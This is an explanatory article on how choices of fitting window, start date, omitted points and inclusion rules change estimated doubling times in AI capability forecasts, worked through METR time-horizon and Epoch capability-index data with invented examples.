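# Choosing the data behind a growth forecast: start dates, omitted points and safeguards

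## What a growth forecast is made from

To make a growth forecast, an analyst fits a curve to dated measurements of some quantity and reads off the curve's value at a later date. In artificial intelligence, the measurements are mostly scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and estimates of training compute (the amount of arithmetic computers do to produce a model). Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) extended one such curve in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and projected that, sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031, AI systems would be able to complete month-long software tasks about half the time. An analyst can do the arithmetic by hand, but most of the difficulty is in first choosing which measurements to use.

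### From a table to a line

The table lists four scores that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published in January 2026. Each score is the number of minutes a skilled person needs for a software task that the model completes about half the time.

| Model | Release | Score (minutes) | Base-2 logarithm of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 5.91 |
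| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 8.32 |

On a chart with an ordinary vertical axis, GPT-4 would be near the bottom and most of the visible rise would be in 2025. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal multiples, so the step from 4 minutes to 8 minutes is as tall as the step from 4 hours to 8 hours. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year (exponential growth) is a straight line on this scale, which is easy to fit and extend. The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times 1 must be doubled to reach it, so one unit in the last column is one doubling.

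Logarithms also keep the largest values from dominating the fit. A 20% error is 64 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 42 seconds for GPT-4, so a line fitted to the raw minutes would depend almost entirely on the latest models.

The line has the form y = a + bt, where y is the logarithm of the score, t is the time in years since the first measurement, a is the line's height at the start and b is its slope. No line passes through all four points. A point's residual is the vertical gap between it and the line. The line is fitted by least squares, which means choosing the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Because of the squaring, a residual of 2 counts four times as much as a residual of 1, so a single odd point can tilt the line.

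For the four models above, least squares gives roughly y = 1.70 + 2.41t. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the largest residual. The line's value at its release date corresponds to 84 minutes, but METR measured 60.

The doubling time follows from the slope. When y is a base-2 logarithm, the score doubles each time y rises by 1, which takes 1/b years at b units a year. With b = 2.41, the doubling time is 0.415 years, or about 152 days. With natural logarithms, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the slope, and with base-10 logarithms it is 0.301 divided by the slope.

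The forecast is the date when the line reaches a working month of 167 hours, which is 10,020 minutes and has a base-2 logarithm of 13.3. The line reaches that value 4.8 years after GPT-4's release, around the start of 2028. The calculation doesn't test whether growth will continue at the same rate. The date also depends on the four models picked for a short table, and would change if four others were used.

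Kwa and colleagues used more models over a longer period, 2019 to early 2025, and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They computed the interval by randomly resampling their tasks and test runs 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. The interval therefore reflects chance in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but not uncertainty about which years or models belong in the fit.

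### What one data point is

In the three series that matter most for the argument about fitting windows, each point is an estimate or the output of a statistical model, though forecasters often treat the points on such a chart as raw observations.

The scores in the table are time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the measure as the task duration, in human expert time, at which an AI agent has a given predicted chance of success, usually 50%. In the original work, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, from one-second multiple-choice questions to software projects of 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Each model then made about eight attempts at each task. For each model they fitted an S-shaped curve,

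chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the task's length, β sets the steepness and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The value h is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. That single number, plotted at the date when the developer announced the model, is one data point.

Such a point is fairly uncertain. METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. That version of the test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. Much of this uncertainty has little effect on the growth rate, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than any one horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler,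 2026), a reanalysis from November 2026, supports this view. It carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. It could not test whether METR's stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks, a bias that could change the slope.

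Errors that differ between early and late models are more serious. When METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The line became steeper because early points fell and late points rose. METR revised the measure again in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. A forecaster who joins points from different versions of the suite may mistake the effect of new tasks for a change in the growth rate.

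A logarithmic axis also gives every tenfold increase the same height, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that these increases are not equally hard for AI systems. They re-estimated the horizons of 26 systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere, so a model gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Even if ability improved at a steady pace, the plotted horizon would rise sharply as models crossed the range where difficulty is nearly flat.

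The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field. Single benchmarks wear out, because once most models score near 100% the test no longer separates them. The index therefore combines many benchmarks, 41 by the count in Epoch AI's *Overview*, into one score per model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)),

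where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the sharpness with which scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the table of benchmark results, without using release dates, so a straight trend over time is a finding and was not put in by assumption. One data point is a model's average estimated C, with a 90% interval around it. To qualify, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

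ECI points have no natural zero. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and a "doubling" from 75 to 150 would mean nothing. Forecasters therefore fit the line to the score itself, rather than to its logarithm, and state growth in points per year. In effect, the index already behaves like a logarithm. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, uses an earlier scale on which each unit is worth more than 20 of today's points. It reports that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, and that capability on this scale tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly closely. By the paper's conversion, gaining 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, which is a doubling every four to five months. Steady growth in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in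 the time horizon. Every score depends on the whole table of results, so a new benchmark can shift the scores of old models.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, abbreviated as FLOP. Some developers publish the number. When they do not, Epoch AI prefers, in *Estimation*, to calculate it from the model's design and data; for common language models it is about 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data. The alternative is to estimate it from the hardware. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. Epoch assumed that training ran at 30% of that peak, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. If it had assumed 50%, the top of the usual range, the estimate would have been two-thirds higher. For the most secretive developers, Epoch sometimes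 infers compute from benchmark scores, and it warns against using those estimates to study how benchmarks relate to compute.

Epoch gives each record a confidence label. It expects, with 90% probability, that "confident" values are within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" values within a factor of 10 and "speculative" values within a factor of 31. GPT-4, probably the best-known model of its period, is labeled "speculative". A factor of 31 is about five doublings, so if a few such models fall at one end of a short window, the slope may depend a good deal on guesses.

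### The choices before the fit

After choosing a data series, the analyst still has to make several choices, including the start date. This is the first date in the fitting window, the span of dates whose points go into the fit. The start date can change the estimated doubling time a good deal. METR's January 2026 data give a doubling time of 196 days if the window starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024.

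An inclusion rule determines which models count. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four such rules. One keeps only record-setting models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model when they came out. Another keeps the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two convert the records into daily values so that a burst of releases does not look like faster progress. One of these holds the best score flat until the next record, and the other draws a straight line between records.

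The analyst may also allow a breakpoint, a date when the trend can change slope, and either choose that date from knowledge of the field or have an algorithm search for it. Finally, the analyst chooses a family of curves. Epoch AI fitted eight, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Four inclusion rules and eight curves make 32 possible fits for one series, and three start dates would raise that to 96. Epoch reported that its broad conclusions held under all four of its inclusion rules, which a reader could not have known from one chart.

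Choosing a window means trading bias against variance. Bias is the average error of an estimate over many imagined repetitions of the data, and variance measures how widely the estimates would scatter. A short window gives high variance because few points determine the slope. With evenly spaced points and independent noise, halving the window multiplies the variance of the slope by about eight. A long window gives lower variance, but if the trend changed partway through, the line blends an old growth rate with the current one and the result is biased, so a short window can be the right choice.

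### Cherry-picking with and without intent

Cherry-picking means choosing data for the result they give. An advocate who tries twenty start dates and publishes the steepest trend line is doing it on purpose. Psychologists have studied the more common case, in which people cherry-pick without meaning to mislead.

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called the many decisions an analyst makes, such as when to stop collecting data or which observations to drop, "researcher degrees of freedom". In roughly 30 journal articles, they found several rules for deciding which reactions were "too fast", including cut-offs that ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds. None of these rules was necessarily wrong, so an author could defend whichever one gave the better result. They then simulated 15,000 data sets in which no real effect existed. A single test without such freedom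 should report an effect in 5% of them. Freedom over one decision raised the rate to between 7.7% and 12.6%, depending on the decision, and freedom over four together raised it to 61%. They blamed ambiguity and the wish for a publishable finding, and said that malice was not needed. These percentages apply to small psychology experiments, not to growth rates, but the same mechanism can affect a growth forecast because a start date is at least as easy to defend after the fact as a reaction-time cut-off.

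In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argued that the problem arises even when the analyst runs a single analysis. They write an analysis as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices about exclusion, coding and method. An analyst who settles φ in advance avoids this problem, while one who tries many versions of φ and reports the best is fishing. Gelman and Loken think most researchers run one calculation but would have made different choices had the data looked different, which they write as T(y; φ(y)).

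Suppose a forecaster sees that time horizons rise faster from 2024. They recall that developers introduced reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) that year, so they fit one line from 2024 onwards. That is a good reason, but if the bend had appeared in early 2023, the release of GPT-4 would have been an equally good reason to start there. The usual error bar doesn't account for the line the forecaster would have drawn in that case.

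Michael Wiebe, then a doctoral student in economics, objected in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, that the examples look like ordinary multiple testing, where a researcher runs many regressions and reports the significant ones. On Gelman and Loken's account, the difference is that the researcher never ran the other regressions. A forecaster can therefore truthfully say "I only fitted one line" and still have an overconfident result.

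Disclosure helps when researchers are honest. Simmons and colleagues would require authors who drop observations to report the result with those observations included, but they concede that their rules do not stop deliberate deception. Gelman and Loken note that forking paths do little harm where real differences are large and measurements are precise. For example, no defensible window would turn the rise from GPT-2's two-second horizon to the 110 minutes of OpenAI's o3 into a decline. Whether growth sped up in 2024 depends on a much smaller difference, and METR's January 2026 data include only 11 record-setting models for testing it.

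## How the start date changes the growth rate

A forecaster who moves the start date trades bias against variance, and the formula for the least-squares slope gives the size of both.

### The error of a short window

For n points with dates tᵢ and logarithms yᵢ, the slope is

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where t̄ is the average date and ȳ the average logarithm. A point's influence depends on its distance from the average date. If one reading is too high by δ, the slope changes by δ(tᵢ − t̄)/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)². A high reading at the end of the window makes the line steeper, and a high reading at the start makes it flatter. At the average date, it only raises the line.

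The standard error is the typical size of the slope's chance error:

SE(b) = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)².

Here σ is the typical scatter of the points around the true line. Analysts estimate it by adding up the squared residuals, dividing by n − 2 and taking the square root. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and that one straight line is right for the whole window.

Suppose developers release r record-setting models a year at even intervals, and the window is L years long. It then contains about rL points, whose average squared distance from the middle is about L²/12. The sum under the root is therefore about rL³/12, which gives

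SE(b) ≈ σ√(12/(rL³)).

The error is proportional to L to the power −3/2. Halving the window multiplies the error by about 2.8, because having half as many points raises it by a factor of 1.4 and spanning half the time raises it by a factor of 2. Cutting a six-year window to two years multiplies the error by 5.2. A window half as long needs eight times as many releases a year to give the same precision.

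### The cost of a long window

Now suppose that the growth rate changed from b₁ to b₂ during the window, and that a share f of the window comes after the change. With evenly spaced points, the fitted slope is on average

b₁ + (b₂ − b₁)(3f² − 2f³).

If the growth rate changed halfway through the window, the fitted slope is midway between the old and new rates. If it changed at the start of the last quarter, the slope moves only 16% of the way to the new rate. For example, if growth rose from one doubling a year to two in the last two years of an eight-year window, the fitted slope would be about 1.16 doublings a year. The forecaster would then report a doubling time of 10.4 months, when the current one was 6 months. More measurements over the same eight years would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

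The next table uses the same change in growth but varies the window. It assumes three releases a year and a scatter of half a doubling, so a typical reading is off by about 40%. Bias is the average fitted slope minus the current rate of 2, and total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error.

| Window | Average fitted slope | Bias | Standard error | Total error |
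|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 years | 2.00 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 years | 1.74 | −0.26 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 4 years | 1.50 | −0.50 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 8 years | 1.16 | −0.84 | 0.04 | 0.85 |

The three-year window has the smallest total error, even though it includes a year of the old growth rate. The two-year window, which starts when the rate changed, does slightly worse. If the rate had risen only from 1 to 1.2, the four-year and eight-year windows would have total errors of about 0.16 and 0.17, and the two-year window would still have an error of 0.35. The best length depends on the size of the change, which the forecaster is usually trying to estimate.

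### Six invented readings

A small example with a known answer shows how erratic growth estimates from short windows can be. Suppose a quantity doubles every 12 months, so its true base-2 logarithms in years 0 to 5 are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the readings in years 2 and 5 are one doubling too high, the forecaster sees 0, 1, 3, 3, 4 and 6.

| Start date | Points in the fit | Slope (doublings a year) | Doubling time |
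|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 6 | 1.11 | 10.8 months |
| Year 1 | 5 | 1.10 | 10.9 months |
| Year 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 12 months |
| Year 3 | 3 | 1.50 | 8 months |

The window starting in year 2 gives the right slope only because its two bad readings happen to cancel. The one at the start lowers the slope by 0.3, and the one at the end raises it by the same amount. Starting a year later removes the first bad reading but keeps the second, which now raises the slope by 0.5 because only three points remain. In the full window, that reading raises the slope by 0.14.

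The forecaster can't see any of this. From year 2 onward, the yearly gains are 0, 1 and 2 doublings, which looks like accelerating growth, so someone who expected an acceleration could easily defend starting at year 3. For a target ten doublings beyond the last reading, the slope from year 3 gives a wait of 6.7 years, while the slope from the full window gives 9 years.

An error bar would help here, because a straight line through three nearly aligned points looks more certain than it is. For the full window, the 95% interval on the slope runs from about 0.77 to 1.46, which includes the true value of 1. For the three points from year 3, it runs from about −2.2 to 5.2, so those readings alone are consistent with a decline.

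### METR's three doubling times

The three doubling times that METR published in January 2026 come from its enlarged task suite, and METR made the same fits on the older suite. Brackets show 95% intervals where METR gave them. The last column applies the enlarged suite's doubling times to Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. A working month of 167 hours is 31 times that horizon, or about five doublings away.

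| Start date | Older suite (days) | Enlarged suite (days) | 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 [162–223] | 196.5 | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165.3 [129–211] | 130.8 [107–161] | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | February 2027 |

The earliest and latest dates in the last column are almost 18 months apart, entirely because of the start date. The uncertainty in Claude Opus 4.5's own horizon matters less. Projecting from the bottom and top of METR's interval (170 and 729 minutes) instead of from 320 minutes gives dates about 6 months apart at the fastest doubling time and about 14 months apart at the slowest. Kwa and colleagues made the same comparison with an earlier model, o1, whose horizon was 39 minutes. Halving that horizon would delay the arrival of a month-long horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

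Moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 shortens the doubling time by 55%, but when ErnestScribbler tried varying the human task times, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

The enlarged suite left the doubling time since 2019 almost unchanged and cut the one since 2023 by a fifth. Part of the reason is that the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. These models have a large influence on the slope from 2023 because they are its first points, but little on the slope from 2019, where they are near the average date. METR also did not rerun the models from before 2023, so the 196.5-day doubling time since 2019 combines older-suite values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with enlarged-suite values for all later models.

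A slope ratio is the growth rate after a breakpoint divided by the rate before it. Dividing 196.5 by 88.6 doesn't give this ratio, because the three doubling times come from overlapping data and the window from 2019 includes the fast growth of 2024 and 2025. If growth did speed up in 2024, the doubling time before then must have been longer than 196.5 days, and the slope ratio must be larger than 2.2.

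Moving the start date even later does not keep raising the growth rate. Four models in the January data set records in 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A line through those four gives a doubling time of about 120 days. Starting the window in April instead of February excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet and lengthens the doubling time to about 158 days. A writer who wanted to show a slowdown could therefore use the same table to do so, based on three points. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months (about 107 days) for 2025, followed by a big jump in early 2026 that it calls unreliably measured.

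These figures predate METR's March 2026 correction of a curve-fitting mistake. METR has since added newer models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and on the same day it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, the three doubling times would give a 16-hour horizon in October, June or April 2026. The 2024 start date best fits METR needing the warning by May, but a measurement near the suite's upper limit is weak evidence for any growth rate. The November 2026 results of Kinniment and colleagues use a revised measure, so a forecaster can't simply add them to the January points.

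### The speed-up of 2024

METR used a long window because a short one had given unstable growth rates. In exploratory work, Kwa and colleagues had measured nine leading or near-leading models from 2023 and 2024, using only tasks that take people a minute or more. Horizons doubled about every six months across all nine models, but about every three months across the 2024 models alone. Only two of the models, both versions of GPT-4, came from 2023, and the researchers concluded that no extrapolation from such data would be robust.

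They therefore wrote 66 very short tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and extend the series back to 2019. The longer window gave their headline doubling time of 207 days. Fitting only models from 2023 to 2025, without the very short tasks, gave 172 days, a difference they judged to be within the margin of error. Fitting only 2024 models, with the very short tasks included, gave 143 days. That is about one and a half times the three months from the exploratory work, so one year of models was not enough to estimate the growth rate even roughly.

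Starting in 2019 made the slope more stable, but the added points were measured differently. GPT-2 could not work with the software that lets models use tools, so the researchers entered a zero for it on every longer task, though removing those zeros made almost no difference. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the researchers tested the closest available substitutes and plotted them at the original release dates. These early models are also furthest from the average date, so they strongly influence the slope.

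Kwa and colleagues noticed the faster growth. The latest model in their data, o3, was above the long-run line by more than chance would usually explain (p = 0.006). But they had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, so they had low confidence in the faster trend and left a formal test for a change of slope to future work. Their central estimate for reaching a one-month horizon was mid-2029, but they calculated that if the 2024–2025 trend continued, there was about a 50% chance of reaching it by the end of 2027.

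That caution was reasonable, and the faster trend has held up fairly well since. By January 2026, METR had results up to Claude Opus 4.5, and a 2024 start date gave a doubling time of 109 days on the older suite, which doesn't include the new tasks. Adding those tasks shortened the doubling time further, to 89 days. On the enlarged suite, the results since 2019 also fit a straight line slightly less well, as one would expect if the slope had changed partway. A forecaster who always insisted on the longest window would have been too slow to accept the change.

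Even if growth has become faster, it may not stay faster. Kwa and colleagues suggest that developers may have sped up horizon growth by training models to take many actions in sequence and rewarding successful outcomes. They think this is more likely than not to keep growth above its earlier rate, but it could also have been a one-time gain from easy improvements, after which growth would slow. In that case, a forecast for 2028 based on the 2024 window would be wrong, even though the window gave the right growth rate for 2025.

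### A cut-off in the capabilities index

The analysis behind Epoch's index also depends on a start date. Ho and colleagues estimated a growth rate of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) using only data from 2023 onward. When they included the earlier data in an appendix, adding about 100 benchmark results, the rate fell to 0.42 units a year (interval 0.37 to 0.46).

The longer window's interval is less than half as wide as the shorter window's, but the two barely overlap. This is what the formulas above predict when growth has changed. Under the paper's conversion to time horizons, the doubling time is about 4.1 months at the faster rate and about 5.4 months at the slower rate. After three years, the faster rate gives a horizon about four times as long.

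The researchers had good reasons for starting in 2023. Their method needs many models tested on the same benchmarks, and they had only a handful of models from 2019 to 2022. They also thought that early models were less representative for forecasting. But they acknowledge that the cut-off "introduces an additional degree of freedom into the analysis that risks overfitting the data". The appendix shows how much the cut-off matters, which is more useful than a defence of the date alone.

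They also tested how well the two windows would have forecast later results. A line fitted to data from 2023 to the start of September 2024 slightly underestimated the best models of the following year. Including the pre-2023 data made the forecast even lower. This favours the shorter window, but the test covers only one period, and the researchers deliberately ended the data just as reasoning models arrived. Ending the data at a known speed-up will make any window that reaches far back forecast too low.

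### A baseline also has a start date

A claim that growth has sped up needs a second window, the earlier period used for comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

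METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of METR's 1.9 ratio reflects a return to a more normal pace, and a baseline that started earlier could give a smaller ratio. The ratio also depends on when the recent window ends. Anthropic had earlier published a ratio of 1.7, and according to Infobae, METR says its figure is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which limits how far outsiders can test other baselines.

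### From a doubling time to a forecast

A revised doubling time can move a widely read forecast by more than a year. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* revised the group's forecast dates for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Two of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had assumed METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

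The forecasters gave three reasons for their new values: the faster growth on METR's enlarged suite, new models that had continued the fast trend from 2024 onward, and their own further analysis of the existing points. The new values are close to METR's doubling time since 2023, which is 4.3 months on the enlarged suite, and well above the 2.9 months since 2024, the steepest trend available.

Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Besides the change in doubling time, Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

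If growth is steadily exponential, going from a one-hour horizon to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 saves 1.5 months per doubling, or more than 16 months in total. Lowering the horizon requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which saves about 6 months at the new rate. AI Futures Project uses a model with other inputs, so these numbers do not reproduce its dates. Lifland's forecast better indicates the effect of the doubling time, because his median moved by about a year and a half even though the update lists no change to his horizon requirement.

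## How omitted points change the growth rate

Moving the start date later drops every point before it. A forecaster can also drop single points from anywhere in the window. The effect on the slope depends on each point's date and its distance from the fitted line.

### Leverage

A point's leverage measures how strongly it can pull a fitted line towards itself. For a straight line through n points, it is

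hᵢ = 1/n + (tᵢ − t̄)²/S,

where S = Σ(tⱼ − t̄)² is the sum of squared distances from the average date. Leverage depends only on the dates, so a forecaster can calculate it before seeing any scores. A point at the average date has a leverage of 1/n. In a long series of evenly spaced points, the first and last have about four times that.

If eᵢ is the point's residual, then dropping the point changes the slope from b to

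b₋ᵢ = b − (tᵢ − t̄)eᵢ / [S(1 − hᵢ)].

Omitting a point causes a large change in the growth rate when the point is far from both the average date and the fitted line. A point with high leverage pulls the line towards itself, which shrinks its own residual. Dividing the residual by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the point's leverage, corrects for this.

A line fitted to the six invented readings (0, 1, 3, 3, 4 and 6, with a true slope of 1) has a slope of 1.11 doublings a year. The table shows the slope after dropping each reading in turn.

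| Dropped reading | Leverage | Residual | New slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 0.52 | −0.05 | 1.10 |
| Year 1 | 0.30 | −0.16 | 1.09 |
| Year 2 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| Year 3 | 0.18 | −0.39 | 1.13 |
| Year 4 | 0.30 | −0.50 | 1.18 |
| Year 5 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The readings in years 2 and 5 are both one doubling too high. Year 2 has by far the larger residual, but dropping it moves the slope slightly further from the true value. Dropping year 5 brings the slope to exactly 1, the true value. The year 5 residual is only 0.38 because that reading pulls the end of the line up towards itself. A line fitted without it misses it by 0.80. An analyst who removed the point that looked worst on the chart would therefore drop year 2 and make the slope slightly less accurate.

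In real data, one point can affect the growth rate far more than the others. A line fitted to four METR horizons (GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5) has a doubling time of 152 days. GPT-4 is almost two years older than the next model, which gives it a leverage of 0.95. It also has the smallest residual of the four, so it would not stand out on the chart. Dropping it shortens the doubling time to about 110 days. Dropping any other model, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its large residual, changes the doubling time by at most four days.

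Even with more data, leaving out the newest models can change the estimated growth rate more than most other choices do. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, gives a recent doubling time of 2.7 months for one of its measures. Its sensitivity analysis repeats the fit under many variations, with 1,000 random draws for each. Dropping the two newest models lengthens the doubling time to 3.0 months, one of the largest changes in the analysis. It also weakens the evidence that growth had sped up, because 82% of the draws show a change of slope, compared with at least 91% under every other variation.

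### Choosing which models count

The comparison of task suites that METR (2026) published in January includes older-suite horizons for ten models released in 2025. Fitting a line to different subsets of the ten gives these doubling times:

| Models kept | Number | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 150 days |
| Record-setting models | 7 | 147 days |
| All except Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 186 days |
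| Anthropic's models | 6 | 129 days |
| OpenAI's models | 3 | 246 days |

The 95% interval for the doubling time using all ten points is about 110 to 235 days, so most of these differences could be due to chance. A writer could still pick Anthropic's models and report growth almost twice as fast as a writer who picked OpenAI's. Most of that gap comes from Claude Opus 4.5, the last point in the window, which has a horizon of 289 minutes on the older suite, compared with 173 minutes for an OpenAI model released five days earlier. Without Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's models give a doubling time of 185 days.

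Keeping only record-setting models made almost no difference here, but the rule has a known bias. It keeps models that set records only because their measurements came out high, and it drops models whose measurements came out low. If every new model were equally capable and measurements scattered by half a doubling, the best of two readings would be 0.28 doublings too high on average, the best of five 0.58 and the best of ten 0.77. A chart of records would therefore show growth even though AI had stopped improving, and it could never show a decline.

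In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect, known as the winner's curse, on public leaderboards, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks with results for 173 models. They ranked the models again on 5,000 random samples of the tasks, each smaller than the full set. They measured how far each sample's winner scored above its own result on all 500 tasks, and scaled the average excess to the size of the full set. By this estimate, the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

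The correction was tested by picking the winner on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring it again on the other half, where being picked gave it no advantage. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it.

This inflation biases the growth rate upwards only if later records are more inflated than earlier ones, and there are reasons to expect they are. The first model in a series has no rivals, so it gains nothing from selection. Xu and colleagues also point out that many more models now compete and that the gaps between the best ones have narrowed, which makes the winner's curse worse. For time horizons, which double two or three times a year, inflation of a few tenths of a doubling spread over several years would change the slope only slightly. On a benchmark where the typical record adds less than a point, the same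 effect could account for a good part of the apparent progress.

More measurement reduces the bias. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, inflation among closely matched models falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) studies the gains from picking the best of 21 language models for each prompt. It also finds that taking the maximum of noisy estimates overstates performance, and that the excess shrinks as each model makes more attempts.

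Fitting the curve to only one company's models can bias the growth rate upward if that company was catching up, or downward if it was falling behind. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) projected METR's horizons at an 80% success rate to 2030. They plotted all 32 models in METR's file but fitted the curve only to the 10 whose names contained "gpt". This is a poor rule even for studying OpenAI, because it leaves out the stand-in for GPT-3 and o3, which set a record in April 2025. The fit gave a doubling time of about 7 months, which they used to project that AI in 2030 would be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4.

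The omission changed the result little. In a separate table, O'Neill and colleagues report a doubling time of 6.8 months for all 32 models, with an interval of 6.0 to 7.8. Based on the formula, the two results are probably so close because the ten "gpt" models include GPT-2 from February 2019 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025, which kept both ends of the window in the fit. The same rule applied to 2025 alone would have kept very few models and could have changed the result considerably.

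### Removing points that do not fit

Forecasters often remove outliers, points far from the line. Removing an outlier improves the estimate if the point comes from a typing error or a broken test, but if the only evidence against it is its distance from the line, removing it makes the line look more certain than it is. In the six invented readings, year 2 looks most like an outlier. Removing it narrows the 95% interval for the slope from 0.77–1.46 to 0.84–1.44, even though the estimated slope moves further from the true value.

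Removing outliers also makes it harder to notice a change in growth. When a trend speeds up, the first sign is a recent point well above the old line. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was such a point in early 2025, and a rule that dropped points too far from the long-run trend might have removed it. The estimated growth rate would then have stayed at its old value until several more models were released, or longer if the rule removed those too.

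The same problem arises when an analyst selects whole data series by how well they fit. O'Neill and colleagues calculated doubling times for 298 AI metrics, including investment, patents and model size. They kept 158, requiring among other things a positive doubling time, a reasonably narrow interval and a line that explained at least half the variation, and chose 12 of these for their main chart. They accurately label the chart as showing metrics "that exhibit exponential growth", but a reader who took it as a survey of AI metrics would overestimate how many grow exponentially, because the filter removed metrics that were falling or moving erratically.

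### Removing tasks

Dropping tasks from METR's suite can change a model's time horizon. Removing tasks at random mainly makes each horizon noisier, but removing a particular kind of task can also shorten the period the series covers. Without the very short tasks, for example, the series would have to start around GPT-4.

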